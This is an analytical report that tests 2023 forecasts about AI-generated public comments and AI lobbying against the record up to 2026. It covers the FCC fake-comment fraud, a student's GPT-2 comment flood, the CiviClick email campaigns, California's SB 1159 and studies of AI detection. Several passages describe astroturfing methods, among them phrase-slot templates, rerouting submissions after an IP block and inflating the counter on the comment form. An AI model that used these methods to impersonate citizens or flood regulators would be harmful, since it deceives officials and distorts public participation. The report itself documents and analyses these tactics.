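# Schneier and Sanders's 2023 forecasts of AI-written public comments and AI lobbying, checked against the record to December 2026

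## What Schneier and Sanders predicted in 2023

In 2023 Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, both affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, published several essays on how text-generating AI might affect lawmaking in the United States. The first and best known, *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (Sanders and Schneier, 2023), appeared in The New York Times on 15 January, a few weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. They warned that such programs could write to government in bulk, but they worried more that the programs could lobby. Their later essays that year discussed "microlegislation" (small, hard-to-notice changes to a bill that serve a particular interest) and six milestones for AI in politics. Their book *Rewiring Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) covers the subject at greater length, including AI's benefits.

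The forecasts concern two ways Americans address officials. A public comment is a written or spoken submission to a government body about a proposed rule or decision. A constituent letter is a message to an elected official that comes, or appears to come, from someone the official represents. People were faking both on a large scale well before ChatGPT.

### How officials use comments and letters

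Congress often leaves federal agencies to fill in the details of its statutes through rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule and let anyone comment on it. The comment period is generally 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The comments go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking. The agency must justify the final rule from that record and respond to the major criticisms in it, and it may not decide by counting the comments on each side.

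In principle, ten thousand copies of one letter count for no more than one, while a single comment with a new fact or a sound legal objection can count for a great deal. Weiss notes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that courts had blocked federal decisions on three states' plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because officials had failed to consider comments showing that the plans undercut the programme's purposes. Volume still matters, because staff have to sort whatever arrives and an agency can cite a large number of supportive comments to justify its decision.

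Letters to Congress carry no comparable legal duty. Members pay attention to them because the writers vote, and congressional staff report that some kinds of message count for much more than others. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), which draws on nine staff surveys, 94% of staff surveyed in 2015 said that a visit from constituents would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker. The figure for individualised emails was 92%. While 79% of staff said a constituent's personal story would help them, only 18% said they often got one.

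Identical form emails do worse. An older Congressional Management Foundation survey, *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, found that half of staff believed such messages were sent without the constituents' knowledge or consent. Form campaigns are recognizable because their messages are the same, and a language model can make each one different. It can also write the personal stories that few messages include, whether or not they are true.

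These are staff members' opinions about what influences lawmakers, and nobody in the surveys traced a vote to a letter. More mail also helps only up to a point. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, the political scientist Neblo (2025) told a House committee that message volumes regularly overwhelm offices and that low-effort digital channels can make messages look less authentic to staff.

### Fake comments before ChatGPT

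Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment, to generate more than 8.5 million fakes in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million opposing repeal, and another 1.6 million opposing it came from a source the office did not identify.

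The industry's effort was astroturfing, making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. It relied on impersonated comments, sent in the names of real people who had not authorised them. The campaign hired marketing companies to sign people up, but the companies copied names and addresses they already held, and in one case details from a data breach, and reported that the people had agreed. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more faced penalties in 2023, two of them for fabricating responses for 1.5 million consumers, according to The Independent.

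The January op-ed gives a far smaller number for the same docket, "at least a million" automatically drafted comments. It cites no source, but the figure fits an analysis by the data scientist Jeff Kao. Fortune (2017) reported that Kao judged more than a million pro-repeal comments likely fake from their wording. Kao looked for text that software had assembled, while the attorney general counted fake comments however they were written. The op-ed's figure is therefore defensible for automated drafting, but it leaves out most of the fraud.

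The drafting was primitive. Weiss reconstructs part of a sentence from one campaign of 1.3 million comments. It has eight slots, each with three interchangeable phrases, which yields 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Anyone who compared a few hundred comments could see the pattern. The comments may not have changed the outcome, since the FCC voted 3–2 for repeal that December but had proposed it before the first comment arrived. Internal documents described the industry campaign's aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

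In October 2019, Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate, used a language model to write public comments on Idaho's application to change its Medicaid programme. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), he had seen how much advocacy groups valued comment periods and realised how easily a bot could flood them. He further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about other states' Medicaid plans, with the place names changed to Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000, kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, and had a bot submit them over four days.

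The bot's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments on the application. The website blocked Weiss's IP address after 897, so the bot sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss then asked 108 paid survey respondents to tell a sample of the bot's comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. After the comment period, he gave the agency a list of his submissions and withdrew them.

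The result is solid evidence that a student with an old laptop could fill most of a docket with unique, relevant text. It is weaker evidence about whether officials could detect such comments, because Weiss had thrown out about half of what he read, the comments in the survey were short, and the judges were workers recruited online, not the officials who review Medicaid comments.

The two episodes show why three questions about any such campaign need separate answers: whether the named senders were real and willing, whether AI wrote the text, and whether the messages changed a decision. In the FCC docket, millions of the named senders did not exist or had not agreed to the use of their names, no language model was involved, and the effect on the vote is unknown. In Idaho, a language model wrote all the comments, Weiss's bot used nobody's name, and he withdrew them so that they would not count.

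### The warnings of 2021

The attorney general's findings prompted Schneier and the political scientist Henry Farrell to write *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* in May 2021, two years before the essays at issue here. They argued that the FCC fakes had been crude enough for investigators to catch, and that GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, would let the next campaign give every comment its own wording, style and examples. They worried about fake support for unpopular positions, but worried more that officials might stop believing any public comment at all. Influence would then pass to lobbyists, who can at least prove who they are.

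Schneier and Sanders wanted criminal penalties for firms that fabricate messages from citizens, and liability for the businesses that hire those firms. Their essay overreaches in saying that Weiss's comments fooled Medicaid's administrators. His experiment showed only that the website accepted the comments and that survey respondents could not spot them.

Sanders and Schneier published a technical paper the same year on the idea that would dominate the op-ed. *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021) uses "hacking" for any strategy that follows a system's rules but defeats their intent, as a tax loophole does. It considers what data an AI would need to hack a legislature. One answer is a network in which each of *n* people (legislators, lobbyists, constituents) is a point with *m* recorded features, such as party or seniority, stored in an *n* by *m* table.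 A second array, *n* by *n* by *p*, holds *p* facts about the link between each pair, such as how often they talk. A model trained on enough networks with known outcomes might predict a bill's outcome, infer an undeclared legislator's position from those of close colleagues, or guess at undisclosed contacts.

Sanders and Schneier acknowledged that such training typically takes hundreds of points, thousands of links or thousands of whole networks, depending on the task, and that they knew of no dataset made for the purpose. They judged human operators using AI for narrow jobs "a more viable near-term threat" than an autonomous system. They also saw the difficulty of politics as a safeguard, since clever people have failed for generations to control political outcomes. The version they revised after the op-ed cites expert surveys for a point of no return that could come "within just a few decades".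 The op-ed is less specific about timing.

### The op-ed of January 2023

The full text is on Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Sanders and Schneier first argue that ChatGPT could write regulatory comments, letters to local newspapers, and posts on news sites and social media millions of times a day. They say it could do the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election, without that agency's reported multimillion-dollar budget and hundreds of staff. They then recall the FCC docket and Weiss's test before moving on from such messages, which they call "just the beginning".

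Schneier and Sanders most feared a system that could choose whom to lobby. It would find the member of Congress with the most leverage over, say, corporate taxation, approach undecided members of the relevant committee, and then target the majority party as the bill neared a floor vote. It might look for members who have influence with the leadership but a low public profile, and so less competition for their attention, or work out which outside group sways a given member and how large a donation would sway the group. A chatbot would then write the messages, or human lobbyists would deliver them in person. Schneier and Sanders argued that the system needs both targets and messages, because mass comments "only get you so far" and a list of names is no use without something to say to them. In January 2023, they considered precise targeting the only missing part.

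Schneier and Sanders made two further claims based on AI's speed. Lobbyists' expertise is expensive because it takes decades to build, and AI could "theoretically" match it faster and for less money. Lobbying firms also tend to stay in one state because law and procedure differ so much between states. An AI that could handle those differences could let a single firm try to place language in every bill before Congress, or in all the state legislatures.

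The op-ed predicts that AI "will probably make the already influential and powerful even more so", because lobbying still requires money and insiders with access to lawmakers. It acknowledges that cheap strategic advice might help people who could never afford a lobbyist.

That "probably" stands out. The title describes a hijacking in progress, but the argument rests mostly on "could", which appears more than a dozen times, along with "maybe", "perhaps" and "imagine". The piece gives no dates or numerical probabilities. Its firmest forecast, the one about power, comes in a sentence that begins by calling the future "impossible to predict".

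### The follow-up of February 2023

A few days after the op-ed, The New York Times printed a reply written by ChatGPT. Sanders and Schneier responded with a second essay, the Belfer Center's *We Don't Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI*, dated 9 February. It is mostly about remedies, but they make firmer predictions in it than in the op-ed. Tools that try to tell AI text from human text "will fail", they write, because the models that generate text are improving too fast. They also object to such tools because a filter would shut out the many real people who will use AI to put their views into words or to translate them. They argue that if a message matches what a real person intends, it should not matter who or what drafted it.

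Schneier and Sanders are nearly as wary of identity checks. They say that stricter verification, aggressive screening and longer comment periods may each have some value, but that they all favour the status quo and don't make powerful actors less powerful. They propose measures familiar from older reform campaigns: limits on political donations, fuller disclosure of lobbying, and higher penalties for organisations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents, including those that claim not to have known. Above all, they want to make it easier for people to take part, with paid leave to testify and childcare at public meetings.

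These positions are in some tension, because a penalty for impersonation does little unless someone can establish who sent what. The FCC case suggests investigators can do that without analysing prose. The attorney general's investigators obtained internal documents and traced the names back to the marketing companies, but this took until 2021, more than three years after the repeal.

Readers of the reprint, Schneier on Security's *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, debated the claim about power. One asked what would be wrong with private citizens gaining a lobbying group's ability to target legislators. Another replied that being eloquent does not give someone a lobbyist's resources. The op-ed does not resolve this disagreement, which depends on what people do with the tools.

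### Six claims to test

A statement that something could happen is hard to prove wrong without a deadline, because even if it has not happened by December 2026, it still could. It is also too easy to prove right, since Weiss had shown that AI could write public comments more than three years before the op-ed appeared. Sanders and Schneier also say that AI lobbying may be hard to detect, especially where it guides human lobbyists, so finding no cases of it would be only weak evidence against them.

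The fairer test is to read each "could" as a warning that the event was likely enough to matter, and check whether it had happened by December 2026 and on what scale. Each claim gets one of four verdicts. It is "borne out" if good evidence documents what Schneier and Sanders described, "partly borne out" if the evidence covers only part of it, "contradicted" if the evidence points the other way, and "not shown" if the evidence cannot settle the matter.

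1. AI writes comments and constituent letters in bulk. This needs a count of messages and a sound reason to think a language model wrote them, such as the vendor's own account or a reliable analysis of the text. Stolen names are not enough, since the FCC docket had millions of those and no language model.

2. The cost falls steeply. Budgets or price lists would show it, set against the 50 cents or so that each fake comment cost the broadband industry. That price bought a name and address as well as some words, and AI makes only the words cheaper. For lobbying proper, the comparison is with what human strategists charge.

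3. AI targets officials precisely. Someone would have to show that a model chose which officials to approach, and when, and that a campaign acted on the choice. Matching a sender's postcode to the right representative is an old trick and does not qualify. Whether the targeting worked is a further question.

4. One operator campaigns in many jurisdictions at once. National groups managed this long before ChatGPT, so the evidence has to show AI doing the part that the op-ed considered hard, which is adapting to each state's law and procedure.

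5. The already powerful gain most. One rich client's campaign proves little here. The claim calls for a comparison of who uses the tools and what they get for it, and clear gains by small groups with no lobbyist would count against it.

6. Detection fails. Error rates on real comments are the best evidence, and a single exposed campaign is poor evidence either way, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Catching a false sender is also different from catching AI text. An official who telephones a supposed commenter and hears "I never wrote that" has found an impersonation, and still has no idea what wrote the comment.

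## The email campaigns in California and North Carolina

Three people in Southern California gave their air regulator almost that answer when it asked them about emails sent under their names. The emails were part of a campaign of more than 20,000 messages against new rules on gas heaters. The regulator's board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Similar emails reached air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area and county commissioners in North Carolina. All three campaigns used software from companies that advertise their use of AI, so they are an obvious place to look for the bulk messages that Sanders and Schneier forecast.

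### The vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which covered gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set targets for manufacturers to make electric heat pumps 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. Households could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the cut in smog-forming nitrogen oxides would save about 2,500 lives.

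Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran an email campaign against the rules through CiviClick, a Washington company. CiviClick sells software that recruits people to a cause and sends messages to officials in their names, and bills it as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times brought the campaign to wide attention in February 2026 with an investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had told a trade magazine that the company approached more than half a million people in the region and generated over 20,000 messages. Items on the board's agenda usually draw fewer than ten comments.

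Klink has not said who paid or how much, so the price per message cannot be compared with the broadband industry's 50 cents. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent of Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but this connection does not prove that it paid for the emails. The board voted on 6 June 2025 and sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for their return.

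### Who sent the emails

The volume and content of the emails made staff suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages from supposedly different people came from a single CiviClick address. The district then asked 172 of the named senders whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent their emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

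Three denials out of five replies are too few to establish that most of the people named would deny sending an email. If the five were a random sample of everyone named, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share who would deny it would run from 14.7% to 94.7%. Applied to 20,000 emails, that is about 2,900 to 18,900 impersonated comments. A hundred replies in the same proportion would have narrowed the interval to between 50% and 70%.

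The five were also not a random sample, because they chose to reply and 167 others did not. The share of denials among the 172 would be under 2% if all the silent people had sent their emails, and 99% if none had. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Someone startled to learn of an email in their name has more reason to reply than someone who clicked "send" and forgot about it, but no reply would come from a made-up sender or an abandoned mailbox.

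A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four denied sending anything, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had campaigned for the rules, and the four may include some of the district's three. The denials are good evidence that some comments in the batch were sent in people's names without their consent, but they don't show whether there were a few or thousands. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent.

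### Whether AI wrote them

The Los Angeles Times reported that a platform "powered by artificial intelligence" had generated the emails, but added that it was "not clear how AI was deployed". CiviClick had not yet answered the newspaper's questions. Clevinger later told both the newspaper and Takemura that the company had not used AI to generate messages in this campaign, though it does offer clients AI that personalises them. Supporters answer questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and the software tailors an email to their answers. CiviClick also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. This targets potential senders, whereas the op-ed's forecast was about targeting officials.

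Neither the marketing nor the denial is strong evidence. A company that advertises its use of AI has a commercial reason to exaggerate it, so its slogans are a poor guide to any one campaign. By the time the denial was published, advocates were asking prosecutors to investigate, which gave Clevinger a reason to play down AI's role.

District staff examined the emails' language patterns and metadata but could not say for certain whether AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Other agencies would face the same difficulty. Identical emails suggest a template, which a person or a language model could have written. Varied emails may come from a model, from many different people, or from phrase-swapping software like that used in the 2017 FCC docket. Metadata can link a message to a company's servers without showing who wrote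 it. Someone who willingly sent an email may also have asked ChatGPT to draft it. Firm proof would probably have to come from the company's own drafts, software logs or contract with Klink.

Participants in the debate soon stopped making these distinctions. In June 2026, about three months after Clevinger's denial, *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill prompted partly by this case, quoted the bill's author on "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI". A coalition of local governments told the committee that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the messages, though the district had found three such people. South Coast is a documented case of bulk emails and some impersonation, but it does not meet the test for AI-written comments.

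### What moved the board

Unnamed insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had "almost certainly" influenced the decision. Klink went further in a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections in August 2025, saying the platform had "made the ultimate difference". After reporters began asking questions, he made a more modest claim, telling the newspaper that the emails were "an important part of a larger outreach effort" in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

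The second account fits the rest of the evidence better. Southern California Gas and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. A Sierra Club manager interviewed for Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* said lobbying had also helped weaken the proposal before it reached the board. About 250 people joined the June meeting in person or online. Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025), which a supporter of heat pumps wrote days later, describes dozens of speakers against the rules, including Orange County realtors and chamber of commerce lobbyists.

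The board also faced a legal threat from Bill Essayli, a US attorney in California, who warned in the weeks before the vote that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Members had reason to take the threat seriously, since a federal appeals court had in 2023 struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small effect from the emails could have been decisive. But a member who had heard from local mayors and been threatened with a lawsuit had grounds to vote no without reading the emails. "Almost certainly" is too strong for evidence from unnamed staff and a consultant promoting his work. The seven members who voted no could settle the matter, but the district's spokeswoman would not comment on what had influenced them.

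### The Bay Area emails

The Bay Area campaign was much smaller, but the evidence of impersonation is better. The Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by a business group, the Bay Area Council, used the Speak4 platform to email board members of the Bay Area Air District. The emails called for studies of the economic and social impact of air rules, which the district already conducts, as the law requires. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026), a Sierra Club press release, reports that the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group critical of the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten had been sent without the named person's consent. "This was forged," one of the ten, Anthony Clewis, told the newspaper.

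Ten of the 85 emails is 12%, a minimum that does not depend on guesses about the people the newspaper did not reach. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) later went beyond what the Chronicle established by treating all 85 emails as the work of a software company and not of concerned residents. Speak4 advertises AI features, but that does not show that AI wrote these messages.

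Green's main finding is that Chevron, which owns a refinery in the area, gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not answer questions about what the payment was for. The Chronicle reported on the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them. The payment may have supported the council's later lobbying.

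The effect on policy is unclear here too. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the council claimed victory. But on 13 May the climate group Evergreen Action praised the board's "decision to move forward" (*Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies*, 2026). In October Green still described the rule's future as uncertain.

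### The pipeline emails in North Carolina

In July 2025 the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails in support of a gas pipeline. The energy company Williams wanted to lay 24 miles of new pipe in the area as part of an expansion of its Transco system. One commissioner, Dan Besse, put the total at 1,000 to 1,500 messages. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) describes near-identical emails arriving at all hours, including one from "sexdemon@mocospace.com".

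Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, replied to the emails as they would to any constituent's letter. Besse told Carolina Political Review that everyone who answered denied sending the email (*A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired*, 2025). Martin said nobody had ever written back to deny sending a message in earlier mass campaigns. The commissioners, who had no list of senders and no analysis of the text, discovered the problem because the emails carried real people's return addresses.

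The accounts from Williams and CiviClick are hard to reconcile. A CiviClick representative said residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page, after being able to check the draft, and some might have forgotten doing so. Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that outside groups had sent them. When Besse asked whether people had agreed to this message, Atchie answered that they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". If so, some senders were real people who had agreed to support energy projects in general but not to send a letter about this pipeline, and neither "willing" nor "impersonated" describes them well.

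Clevinger said an unnamed third party had used his platform on behalf of Williams. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone," he told Soraghan. "We're a conduit." But he had said of the South Coast campaign that "we conducted aggressive omni-channel outreach" to people in the company's own database. Who recruits the senders matters for liability, because the recruiter is the one in a position to know whether they agreed.

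On 28 August the board of four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny the pipeline a permit unless its safety and environmental concerns were resolved. Besse had doubted that a critical resolution would get even four votes. Martin said the emails made people wonder what else the company was not telling the truth about. Their accounts are the best evidence in the three cases that the messages affected officials, because both men were there and neither was promoting a campaign, but the effect was the opposite of what the sender wanted. The emails probably don't fully explain the vote, since the resolution gives other reasons and commissioners in neighbouring Guilford County had unanimously passed a milder one in June, before the Forsyth emails started.

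CiviClick markets an AI message generator and claims that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag its emails as form letters. The Forsyth emails were nearly identical, so they were easy to recognise as a campaign. They lacked the variety that Sanders and Schneier expected AI to supply, either because the client did not use the tool or because the tool did not work.

### Requests for an investigation

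Prosecutors could demand the company records that would settle who agreed to what and which software wrote the emails. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reported that advocates asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney in February 2026 to investigate the South Coast campaign. A similar request about the Bay Area campaign followed in March. According to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 22 state and local elected officials later backed an inquiry into both campaigns. No formal investigation had opened by mid-March, when Takemura wrote, and no charges or official findings appear to have followed by December.

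### California's SB 1159

The legislature moved faster. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no vote against the bill at any stage. The governor signed it on 30 September, and under California's usual timetable it will take effect on 1 January 2027.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the terms "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and the coast. It also lets agencies use certain tools to check whether AI is present.

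The final law kept two amendments that the Assembly committee proposed in June. The first protects people who use AI for their own dealings with government, including as an aid for a disability, provided that the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The second created section 8319 of the Government Code, which bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person took part in a government process but sets no penalty of its own.

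The definition of "person" may change little. According to the committee's analysis, no agency currently treats AI as a person, and it is "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The messages in all three email campaigns carried the names of human beings. Section 8319 addresses the problem more directly, but it applies only if someone used AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, the section would not cover the South Coast emails, no matter how many people never agreed to send them. It would not cover the fake FCC comments of 2017 either. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone used AI, which the South Coast staff could not determine, and that the user knew the representation was false. Other laws on fraud or impersonation might still apply.

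The approved checking tools are unlikely to help. The AI Transparency Act requires developers of large generative systems to offer the public a way to identify their systems' output. These tools cover audio, images and video, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so they might expose a fake speaker on a video call but not an AI-written email.

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill before the June amendments. Oakland Privacy objected that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments had a human author, and could decide accurately only by intruding on commenters' privacy. California's law on local public meetings lets people comment under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore their comment or records request. It also worried about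 researchers and reporters who use AI to file the same request with many agencies. The amendment on personal use addresses part of this concern, but those researchers could still be refused under the condition on volume, since a hundred requests in a day is not obviously "ordinary participation". Both groups argued that agencies already had ways to handle excessive requests.

Like Sanders and Schneier's 2023 advice, the law lets real people write with AI and prohibits AI impersonation. It differs on responsibility, because section 8319 requires knowledge, while Sanders and Schneier would not have accepted ignorance as an excuse. Clients can easily use intermediaries. According to Clevinger, there was another company between Williams and CiviClick.

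South Coast is considering a secure portal for comments and a system that verifies a human behind every submission. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that some agencies were considering screening out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Verifying the sender addresses the harm that people in all three places complained of. Screening the text is the kind of filter that Sanders and Schneier opposed in 2023, though they were also wary of stricter verification. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club wants the South Coast emails investigated, but also told Planning Magazine that new guardrails would discourage people from taking part.

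Cabaldon thinks some of that discouragement is useful. He told the magazine that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort", because officials can tell from the effort how much people care about an issue. Sanders and Schneier wanted to reduce that effort. A confirmation email would take a willing commenter one click, and it would have alerted the people in Forsyth County whose addresses were used without their knowledge.

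## Comment volumes and AI use beyond these campaigns

The three email campaigns came to light because officials or reporters noticed something odd about the messages. Better AI-written comments might go unnoticed individually, but enough of them would still raise the total number of comments. Federal agencies receive far more comments than they did twenty years ago, but much of that growth came before ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have measured AI's share of comments across the government.

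### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Most federal agencies collect comments through the website Regulations.gov. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million comments published there in 62,432 rulemaking dockets. The yearly average was about 46,000 from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Agencies moved to the site gradually, which explains some of the early growth.

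The sixfold increase between the first two periods ended long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The later increase, more than fivefold, is harder to date because the last period includes seven years before 2023 and three after. AI is very unlikely to explain all of it, though the figures are consistent with a smaller effect. If agencies had gone on publishing 279,000 comments a year through 2022, they would have had to publish about 4.4 million a year from 2023 to 2025 to reach the ten-year average. The three averages account for all but just under 2 million of the 19.77 million comments, and almost all of the remainder are presumably from 2026. Volume would then have fallen by more than half in 2026, while AI tools were improving and spreading.

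Agencies also received huge numbers of comments before language models existed. Mendelson (2012) reports about 670,000 comments on whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species, and more than a million on the FCC's 2003 media ownership rules. The FCC kept to its position even though 99.9% of the comments on its rules opposed them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone received as many as 7 million comments a year before January 2017.

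Marcum and Paine found that the growth in comments came from a small number of dockets with very large responses, not from agencies opening more dockets. Such dockets are becoming more common, but few reach 100,000 comments. Two that did in 2026 were the Office of Management and Budget's rule on federal grants, which would give political appointees power over research funding, and a Census Bureau proposal on whom to count. Earlier versions of both rules had drawn little attention. Marcum and Paine, who used to read and answer comments as federal officials, describe the new proposals as dramatic departures, which is reason enough for a large response even without AI.

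According to Tech Policy Press' *The public rejects OMB's federal financial assistance rule*, form letters made up only about 16% of the first 51,000 comments on the grants rule, and 94% of the comments opposed it. A count of form letters can't establish the article's claim that the opposition was "overwhelmingly grassroots", because comments that a language model had reworded one at a time would look individually written.

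### The faulty counter

Many news outlets reported about 500,000 comments on the grants rule. McKenzie (2026), for example, gave 496,769. The agency had posted 164,654 by October.

Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, traced the inflated comment count to a question on the Regulations.gov comment form. Anyone who attached a file could say that it held comments from several people and enter a number up to 999,999, which the site added to the docket's total. In July 2026 they tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket with 310 comments, and by the next day the site showed a total of more than a million.

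In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) established from archived copies of the site's code that the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. The agency did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad also compared the two counts for a random sample of 300 recent proposed rules. The counts matched closely for most rules but were far apart for a few.

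| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated number on the form |
| Bureau of Land Management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Haddad and Marcum's own test |
| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Inflated number on the form |
| Copyright royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Inflated number on the form |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | One posted letter stands for many copies |

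The posted count, by contrast, can understate participation, as the EPA docket shows. In a Fish and Wildlife Service docket on wetland drainage, Outdoor Life found that a petition with 100,277 signatures counted as one comment. Marcum and Paine's totals use posted comments, so the faulty counter did not affect them, but the totals leave out much of this mass mail.

Removing the question may also change what people send. One reader of the July post, who had audited bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020, replied that established organisations had not inflated their numbers. The reader warned that groups that could not report their supporters in bulk would tell each supporter to file separately. The number of posted comments could then jump after September 2026 even if people wrote them the same way as before.

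### How many comments AI wrote

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that people "often" used automation and AI to generate comments on energy projects and green rules, but the passage quoted by Political Wire gives no figure. Two small studies that ran comments through AI-detection software got very different results.

The low figure comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. The think tank used the AI detector Pangram to test all 144 comments in two FCC proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites. Pangram rated 131 (91%) fully human and two fully AI-generated. In one satellite company's filing, the opening sections on the company and foreign ownership scored below 4% for AI, while later sections that restated routine regulatory arguments mostly scored above 50%. Lawyers may have written the core of the filing and used AI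 for the rest.

Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)*, reports the high figure. Her company, Originality.ai, took 1,124 comments to the Education Department on student aid, dropped those under 100 words, and flagged 215 of the remaining 707 (30%) as likely AI-written. Even if people wrote all the short comments, the share would be 19%, provided the detector was right. Originality.ai sells that detector, and the study gives no error rate for comments of this kind.

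Some of the difference is probably real, because trade groups and companies with regulatory lawyers dominated the FCC proceedings, while the student aid docket drew a wider public. The detectors and their thresholds also differed. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release, so a rate of 30% would not be unusual compared with other writing. Neither study of comments surveyed the senders, so a flagged comment could be fraudulent, or it could be a student's own opinion with grammar corrected by a chatbot.

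Lambert also warns that AI text was concentrated in the topics that matter most to policy, citing the 84% of flagged comments that mentioned eligibility, but she gives no comparable figure for the human comments. The flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words against 185, and a longer comment is more likely to contain any given keyword.

People still automate comments without language models. In July 2026 the share of comments supporting a federal gun rule rose from 5.1% to 54% in three days. The rule would make transgender buyers state the sex they were assigned at birth. Assigned Media's *Trump's proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* reports that 2,072 supportive comments followed a single formula: a phrase such as "I applaud", one or two adjectives, a synonym for "policy", and an optional ending. Campaigners used much the same method in the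 FCC's 2017 docket.

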